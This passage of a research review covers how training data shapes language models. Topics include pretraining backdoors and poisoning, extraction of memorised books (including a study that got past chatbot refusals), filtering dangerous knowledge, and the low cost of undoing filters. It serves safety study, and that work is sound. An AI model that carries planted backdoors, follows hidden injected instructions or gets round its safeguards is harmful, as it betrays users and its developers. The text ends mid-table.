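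An attack can fail even with a large amount of poison. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents, and the table shows results for the more effective one. With the same amount of poison and the natural trigger, the other reached only 3.2% at the largest size.

### When later training removes a backdoor

Hu and colleagues' backdoor appeared more often after fine-tuning. With 32 tries per prompt, the largest model issued the command for 30.2% of prompts with the natural trigger before fine-tuning and 92.0% after. The pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and give commands, so it had little opportunity to show the behavior it had learned. Preference training and reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged.

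Zhang and colleagues had more mixed results with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. After fine-tuning and preference training, a trigger still made some models produce gibberish up to 100% of the time. A backdoor that made models repeat their private instructions and planted beliefs about products and facts also survived. A backdoor meant to make models answer harmful requests failed: its trigger often made them produce incoherent text, but they were no less safe by the team's measure. The team suspects that its models, trained on a twentieth of OLMo's usual corpus, may not have been capable enough to learn this backdoor.

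Souly and colleagues removed a backdoor quite easily. They took models that switched to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This offers only limited reassurance, because the new examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write examples against it. Safety training may still happen to cover some of the behaviours an attacker would want.

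The studies also found different effects of model size. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived best in the largest model, whereas clean fine-tuning weakened Graf and colleagues' planted preference most in the larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw a trend with size for only one of their four attacks, the one that leaks private instructions. One possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning seldom contains a trigger, so it leaves triggered behaviour intact but can weaken a general preference. One of Zhang and colleagues' results does not fit this explanation, because their planted beliefs had no trigger and still survived in models with up to 7 billion weights.

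These results only partly fit the later-training view. Clean post-training removes a planted behaviour when the training covers that behaviour, much as Anthropic's training reduced blackmail once it addressed the right kind of reasoning. There is little evidence that post-training also removes the effects of whatever else is in the corpus.

### Medical falsehoods

Poisoned training data can harm people even without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) implanted false medical information in The Pile, a widely used open corpus. According to a summary of the study by NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

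That figure is a share, so it can't show whether the number of documents would have to grow with the corpus. For OLMo 3, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, about 140 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The share is also more likely to matter here than with a backdoor, because a false claim about strokes competes with all the accurate text about strokes. The relevant share is probably the share of text on that subject. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile. Depression, stroke and blood pressure were among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A false claim about an unusual drug therefore has less accurate text to compete with.

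Standard tests may not reveal this damage either. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a framework for hospitals using these systems, describes a poisoning study in which corrupted models gave more harmful answers but could still do well on common benchmarks. It recommends testing specifically for misinformation and checking answers against biomedical databases.

### What carries over to frontier models

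The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. OLMo 3 was trained on more than 20 times as much text. If the required number of documents stays constant, frontier models are easier targets than small ones, because a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant the same few documents. Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that vulnerability increases with size, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. However, the models they compared span only a sevenfold range of sizes, results varied widely between runs, and Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after fine-tuning.

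Many commercial developers also add a midtraining stage, and none of these studies tested whether a backdoor survives one. Developers' filters are mostly secret, so the 0.13% estimate may be far too high or too low for a particular company. A determined propagandist could probably produce enough documents, given the Pravda network's output.

The largest unknown is how well poisoning can plant more complex behaviour. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command and say they haven't shown that an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as writing subtle flaws suited to each piece of software. Souly and colleagues made Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, answer harmful requests after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But they poisoned the fine-tuning data, which outsiders are less likely to reach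 than the open web.

None of these teams poisoned the pretraining of a commercial model. Souly and colleagues state that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack, in which planted text has an effect that survives realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could find out what would happen at full scale by deliberately planting harmless backdoors in a large training run, at several levels of poisoning, and checking which remain at the end.

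*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that when a model retrieves documents or acts as an agent, hidden instructions in text it reads while working are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. An attacker who plants these instructions doesn't have to wait for the next model to be trained or get past the filters on its training data.

### Defences and how well they work

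Filtering removes most planted text, but mainly because it removes most text of any kind. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, OLMo 3's simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages with planted passages, its English filter kept 40.4% of those, and its quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together, the three steps kept the 5.5% in their estimate. They kept 7.2% of pages with their original text, a difference the team doesn't consider significant. The filters judge whole pages, so the text around a short planted passage on a good page helps it pass.

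If a small number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter would also have to catch nearly all of them. If 25,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 98% of them, 500 still get through, twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

Removing duplicates made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test. Their tool looked for copies of whole documents, so it didn't catch the same short passage repeated on different pages. Having a language model rewrite web pages before training, as some developers do, worked better against some kinds of poison. It removed the signal from planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning, because a good paraphrase preserves what a passage asserts, whether or not it is true.

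Provenance checks would use a text's origin instead of its wording. Graf and colleagues propose separating what a site publishes from what outsiders add to it, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous text, and comparing snapshots of a page to find recent additions. They didn't measure how well these methods work. Giving less weight to pages with anonymous text would also reduce the influence of useful material, since discussions among strangers contain much of the web's practical advice.

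Further training on clean data weakens backdoors, but how quickly is hard to predict. Souly and colleagues planted the language switch in Pythia in three ways, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. All three versions worked nearly every time at first, then faded slowly and at different rates. In Llama 3.1, 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples nearly eliminated a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning. Neither experiment shows how much clean text would be enough to remove a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about, because measuring its decline requires the trigger.

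Hu and colleagues therefore have more confidence in controlling what an agent may do. A system can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit its permissions, or ask a person to approve risky commands, and none of these measures requires knowing the trigger. They report no measurements of how well such controls work against their own backdoor. The controls also wouldn't help a patient who asks a poisoned model about a drug, because the harm comes from the answer and there is no command to block.

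## How often a text appears: memorised passages, missing facts and brittle answers

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, whether a backdoor worked depended on how many planted documents the model was trained on. The number of occurrences also matters for ordinary text. A model may reproduce a passage that occurs hundreds of times in its corpus, yet fail to produce a fact that occurs in only a few documents.

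### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if training on that passage caused the model to give it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether its continuation matches the other 50 exactly.

Most deployed models choose each token partly at random, so the result can change from one attempt to the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of an exact match:

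$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the passage. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.9, $p$ would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as extracted when $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. By contrast, in a novel published after the models' training, $p$ was below one in a quadrillion for every passage except popular quotations and the copyright notice.

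Short passages are much easier to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested a 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its corpus and 5,000 from articles written after its training. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it matched 7.5% of the passages it had trained on, but the rate for unseen passages was about 1.8%. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore just predictable text. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. (The 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to be in the training data after all.)

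The same paper shows that a test without such a comparison can mislead. An earlier method seemed to show that models memorise a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it gave the same result for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

### Whole books in the weights

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data. Averages like these are a poor guide to how much of any particular text a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved through each book about 10 characters at a time and recorded how much of it lay in passages the model could reproduce. On average, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorised about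 0.6% of passages from Books3, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

The table gives the percentage of two other books covered by passages with at least the stated probability. All three models trained on Books3.

| Model | First *Harry Potter* book, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 90.9 | 43.3 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
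| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.5 | 4.4 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

*Harry Potter* probably stands out because fans and pirates have copied so much of it onto other websites. The researchers suspected this when they picked popular books for part of their sample, but they didn't count the copies. Their control model, Microsoft's Phi-4, is better evidence that copies matter. It didn't train on whole copyrighted books, yet it could reproduce four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* that contained widely quoted text, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Copies can't explain everything, though, because the two Llama models are close in size but reproduce very different amounts of the same novel.

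A model can also memorise text that nobody could practically extract. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the newer book, excluding quotations from older sources. By this standard, Llama 3.1 had memorised 68.5% of the novel, which is the more relevant figure for what the weights contain. But the threshold was only $10^{-21}$. For a passage with probability $p$, it takes about $3/p$ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so a passage at the threshold would take $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. For leaks, the more relevant figure is the 12.3% of the book that could come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

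### Commercial chatbots

Developers train commercial models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and often also filter the output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. It counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table shows its best run for the first *Harry Potter* book.

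| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team had to get around their safeguards. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect a refusal more than a lack of memorised text. The team used different settings for each model and warns against ranking them. Although it chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 had memorised heavily, it recovered 10% or less in most experiments. It recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training.

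Newer models have replaced these four, but the results show that safeguards can leave memorised text in place and make it harder to extract. That matters in copyright lawsuits. For security, a bigger concern is private text, which rarely has many copies. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, including some that appeared in only one training document, though one document can repeat a string many times.

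### What removing duplicates achieves

Web text contains a lot of repetition. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in the web dataset C4. Models trained on such data copied over 1% of their unprompted output directly from it. With duplicates removed, newly trained models produced memorised text a tenth as often and were at least as accurate.

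The benefit of removing duplicates depends on how many copies a passage had. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues examined Lee and colleagues' models. Removing exact duplicates cut the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2% among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. It didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect that any method fast enough for a huge corpus misses some copies, and that a passage with thousands of copies is likely to keep enough to be memorised.

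*Merlin* (2026) summarises research in which a slightly altered copy of a text contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. It also reports Carlini and colleagues' finding that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. These findings help explain why *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, found that removing duplicates had reduced extractable text in the Pythia models only slightly. Nasr and colleagues attributed this to a removal method too coarse to catch enough repetition.

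### Insecure code

Training data can also repeat a mistake because thousands of programmers made it independently, and removing duplicate files doesn't remove this kind of repetition. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, 89 programming tasks where it was easy to introduce well-known security flaws. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. The researchers suggested that Copilot reproduced flaws common in the public code it had trained on.

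That explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the finished model's output. In separate experiments from 2021, Roei Schuster and colleagues showed that insecure training code can cause insecure output. They planted insecure examples in the training data of code-completion models, and the models suggested insecure code more often. To measure how much of an ordinary model's insecure code comes from its corpus, researchers would have to train models on corpora that differ only in their share of flawed code.

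Post-training is another possible cause. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning rewards code that passes tests, and a program can pass every test of its function while leaving a database open to attack. Verbatim copying is probably a minor factor. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that the larger OLMo 3 model reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions from its training data almost exactly, while a reference model used for comparison reproduced 1.2%. Some of these matches probably occur because much code is predictable.

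### Facts that appear in few documents

Models usually learn a fact better when it appears more often in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the team reported evidence that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the team estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with little support in the pretraining data.

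Tests of recent models suggest a different explanation. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test whether 13 models lacked a fact or merely failed to recall it. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that passage, in two wordings and both directions. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

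GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions.

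The scoring rule exaggerates the contrast between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. If 90% of facts passed each test and the results were independent, 99% would count as stored and only 66% as recalled. Real results surely aren't independent, so the effect should be smaller. However, when the questions were multiple-choice, models recognised the answers to reversed questions about as well as those to direct ones, which supports the researchers' diagnosis.

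All these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour, so the test may miss facts that appear on only one obscure page. Smaller models also store less. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models with 4 and 8 billion weights on matching names in a text to database entries, and found that reasoning alone made no significant difference for rare entities. Reasoning did help when combined with a search tool, and a 4-billion-weight model with both beat an 8-billion-weight model without reasoning by 5 to 7 points on those entities. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) argues, more computation can help a model recall a fact stored in its weights but can't supply a missing one.

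*ShadowBench* (2026) tested frontier models on questions that conceal the name of the person or thing they concern, and even these models did better on well-known entities in every category.

### Improbable answers to exact tasks

How often text appears in the training data can affect a model's answers even when the task requires no facts. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding it is mechanical. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would still do worse on such tasks when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words, because the models were trained to predict web text.

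Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's decoding favours the correct word over a similar one by 20 to 1. If both words are equally common in such sentences, the model should choose correctly about 95% of the time. If the wrong word is 50 times as common, the odds become 20 to 50, and the model should choose correctly only about 29% of the time. The more common word also makes the answer read more naturally, so a user may not notice the error.

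*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The preview did better than older models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on the improbable answers.

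Task frequency mattered less. The o1 preview formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, although people normally use the first. On harder versions of the tasks, the model again did better on the common ones. When every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters, a cipher common online, better than text shifted by 12, but only when the answer wasn't highly probable.

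Later evidence is thinner. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model did well on popular shifts but worse on others, and found that more explicit instructions helped more on the unpopular ones. In a single trial in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but failed to encode one. While decoding, it repeatedly expressed doubt about its work because the output "does not make sense in English". These models are well behind the best models of late 2026. An assistant that can write and run a short program can avoid the problem on ciphers, but many requests have no such exact procedure.

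### What frequency leaves in the network

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the effects of frequency inside the network. They studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For some relations, one simple formula approximates how the model gets from subject to answer:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

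Here $s$ is the model's internal activity for the subject (Miles Davis), $o$ is the activity from which it produces the answer (trumpet), and $W$ and $b$ are the same for every musician. The researchers tested the formula by using it to edit the activity for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if these edits worked more than 90% of the time.

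They then counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training text of models with public corpora. The edits' success correlated with these counts at 0.82. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, a clean representation consistently formed once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion weights) and 4,000 for a 1-billion-weight OLMo. How early in training the pairs reached the threshold made no difference.

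A model can answer correctly without such a representation. The 7-billion-weight OLMo named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, although the edits worked only 44% of the time and the pairs had appeared together only about 21 times. Researchers who look only for simple linear structure may therefore miss how a model recalls rare facts.

Measurements inside a model can also be used to estimate how often a term occurs in a corpus. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to do this on one OLMo model, then applied it to GPT-J. There, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% using only the model's output probabilities and 31% for guessing the average. When the program was trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the gain was much smaller, with corresponding figures of 49%, 41% and 41%.

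Individual estimates can be far off. For the constellation Boötes, the program estimated 974,550 occurrences when there were 2,817. For Princess Diana, whose true count was 27,094, it estimated 5,826 when the measurement used Prince William as the subject and 131 when it used Prince Harry. Someone who has the weights but not the corpus can use the method to get a rough idea of which subjects the corpus covers well, but it can't replace a search of the text.

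### When models learn from model output

A growing share of online text comes from language models, and later models train on it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that training each generation of models on the previous one's output can cause model collapse, in which rare content disappears first.

Suppose one page in 1,000 about bleach warns against mixing it with rubbing alcohol. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 pages, which are the only text its successor sees. The probability that none of them contains the warning is

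$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the warning is missing from those pages, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can learn it from them. A warning on one page in 100 would have only a 0.004% chance of vanishing in the first round, but each further round gives it another chance to disappear.

| Generations of 1,000 pages | Chance that the warning has gone |
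|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Chance alone removes variety, since no generation is biased against the warning. In the 16% of cases where the warning survives ten rounds, it is on average about six times as common as at the start. Sharpening a model's probabilities, a common practice, makes the loss much faster. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of a statement with a single alternative falls from 0.001 to about one in a million, and the chance that 1,000 pages all omit it rises to 99.9%.

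The chain collapses because each generation's text replaces the previous generation's. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers normally add new data to what they already have. In their experiments, models didn't collapse when generated text accumulated alongside the original human text. In the bleach example, a developer who keeps the original 1,000 pages keeps the warning, although generated pages may dilute it. Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

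OLMo 3's training is closer to accumulation than to replacement, because its largely synthetic midtraining text adds to the web text from pretraining. But old human text can't cover events that happened after it was written. For those, a developer has to rely on web pages that mix human and generated writing, and may not be able to tell how much of the human writing it has kept.

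## Whether removing dangerous text makes a model that stays safe

Models often fail to learn facts that appear in only a few documents. A developer can therefore remove documents about a dangerous subject from the corpus so that the model never learns it. This data filtering matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. Developers of these models want tamper resistance, meaning a safeguard that takes a great deal of further training to undo.

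### Why ignorance should outlast refusal

Suppose a model has learned ten thousand facts about poisonous gases, and post-training has taught it to refuse questions about them. The facts are still in its weights. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around what a model can already do, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden ability back. The same refusal behavior covers all ten thousand facts, so an attacker who disables it gets access to all of them at once, without knowing any chemistry.

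If the dangerous facts were never in the training corpus, the model has no hidden knowledge of them for an attacker to expose. The attacker has to find documents that contain the facts, and the model has to learn them more or less one at a time. EleutherAI, a research group that helped test this idea, points out in its post *Deep Ignorance* that a model with no dangerous knowledge would be of little use to an attacker even if it never refused a request.

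### A filter for biology text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It is a public benchmark of questions about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but the answers are harmless in themselves.

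Their filter has two stages. The first keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. This stage cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. In the second, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

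The most heavily filtered model was trained without any of the documents that the term list flagged, with no second stage to restore some of them. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. For another version, the midtraining data went through both stages and lost only 4.96% of its documents, because the classifier kept nearly half of those the term list had flagged.

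O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes unwanted text. They also had to fix the benchmark, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, while random guessing should score 25%. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

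| Test | Filtered models | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each answer separately | No better than chance | Slightly more knowledge left |
| Multiple choice | Less knowledge than the unfiltered model | Less still |
| 16 worked examples in the prompt | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
| Further training on the removed kind of biology | Holds more than ten times longer | Fails early |
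| Further training on Wikipedia text | No change | Fails quickly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Further biology training, and answer supplied | Fails | Fails |

Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, and it is more durable than circuit breaking. Training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology restored the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but not in the filtered models, which had never learned it. This result fits the wrapper explanation well.

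The main attack trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. It used the same 24,453 documents from which the team had built its term list, so the simulated attacker had ideal material. The attack was otherwise modest, using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that an attacker who already had the data could undo this safeguard with under $100 of computation. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on how hard the data is to get.

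O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to the midtraining text, hoping this would make a model more resistant to attack than filtering alone. It didn't help, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text taught the models tricks for answering the test questions.

### Filtering words instead of documents

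A page about farming may contain one sentence about a virus, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page. But a model can learn from short passages. In 2019 GPT-2's developers found that it had learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used two methods. The first leaves medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The second also replaces those tokens in the input with a blank marker.

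To find the medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder trained on another company's model. They picked 600 features with medical descriptions and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just the word "catheter". Running the autoencoder over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier.

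On medical text, the largest model with hidden tokens did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering the figure was about one 30th. These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. The study trained each model on a number of tokens $D$ in proportion to its number of weights $N$, so the computation $C$ grows with the square of the size:

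$$C \propto N \times D \propto N^2.$$

Dividing the computation by 7,000 means dividing the size by $\sqrt{7000}$, or about 84. With hidden tokens, the model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 21 million. With document filtering, a model of the same size did about as well as an ordinary one with 330 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending a trend line below the sizes the researchers trained.

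Other tests showed effects in the same direction. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and no worse than unfiltered models on science outside biology and medicine. Token filtering did slightly lower their performance in biology.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering documents made models less resistant to tampering than hiding tokens did. They trained their models further on medical papers and measured how much text each needed to match the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering over circuit breaking. The two studies used different post-training methods, model sizes and tests, so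 it's hard to say which result is more typical.

### A modest result at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report a 33% reduction in harmful capability. The model's accuracy on the relevant questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and since guessing scores 25%, the reduction is

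$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge, so filtering could not remove much. The filter setting the team chose did not significantly reduce the model's harmless abilities. Stricter settings did reduce them, mainly in chemistry and biology.

The study is more useful as evidence that a filter's accuracy on a test set is a poor substitute for training a model and measuring what it knows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the best of several classifiers at spotting harmful documents that the team had generated as a test. But when the team used it to recheck documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated ones. Chen and colleagues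 didn't test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

### Protein models and an eighty-dollar repair

Some of the models that worry biosecurity researchers are trained on proteins rather than ordinary language. A protein language model processes sequences of amino acids as if they were text and learns by filling in hidden positions. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The developers of ESM3-open, a well-known protein language model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data as a safeguard.

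In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering by training models of five sizes, up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Between 35 million and 3 billion weights, filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions of other proteins. The effect grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got bigger.

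About 78% of the measured damage to the largest model's predictions came from one virus family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered model had been especially good. Predictions about mutations hardly changed for some other families. A developer who looked only at the average could easily believe that the filter protected against those viruses too.

Further training on the missing proteins restored the average performance at every size. The computation cost roughly $1 for a model with 150 million weights, $15 for one with 650 million and between $47 and $79 for the largest. The price rises with size, so it might become a real obstacle for much bigger models, but the data won't be one, because most of the relevant sequences are public. That removes the protection on which O'Brien and colleagues were relying. (Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per configuration, and their tests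 measure skill with viral proteins, which is some way from the ability to cause harm.)

### What a filtered model can look up

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. An assistant that can search the web often gets facts it lacks from the search results.

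They reply that a person with access to the same search tool could read the page without a model. Their test can't be used to determine whether that is enough, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The risk comes from a model that helps people do things they could not have worked out from the page, and a model's ability to do this probably depends more on its general ability than on what it has memorized.

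Combining defences gives partial protection. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied abstracts, but an attacker who also trained the model further got past every combination. A company that keeps its weights private has better options because it controls the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a library of sensitive papers. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the background knowledge has to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives monitoring software more to detect.

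### Useful science that goes, and harmful text that stays

Filters also remove knowledge that people want. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their filtered models gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" to common health questions. A filter for actual weapons knowledge should remove far less useful information, but vaccine researchers need some of the virology it would target.

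For private models, Rathi and Radford propose a filtered version for the public and a complete one for vetted users. They found that a developer could train the removed material back in without retraining the model from scratch. Developers can't restrict access this way when the weights are public, because anyone could restore the material, not just researchers.

Weaker filters keep more science but miss more of the harmful text. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate if the model is large enough to learn the wanted material from the remaining text, though it lowers performance on all material to some extent.

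*Beyond Safe Data* warns that a capable model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from permitted text. The protein experiments give evidence for and against this. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the models lost skill mainly on those families, so data on related viruses was a poor substitute. But they also trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in *non-viral* proteins. This closed 63% of the gap on viral mutations between the filtered model and an unfiltered model without that training. When the unfiltered model received the same training, it stayed ahead.

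So far, filtering has worked better on larger models in both the medical and the protein experiments. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The largest model of publicly known size in these studies had 6.9 billion weights, which is too small to show whether the trend will reverse.

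### Why attitudes are different

Filtering out text that displays a bad attitude can make a model behave worse. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages instead of deleting them, and tested each part of their method on a model with 1.7 billion weights. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded. From the third row on, each row adds to the one above it.

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
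|---|---|
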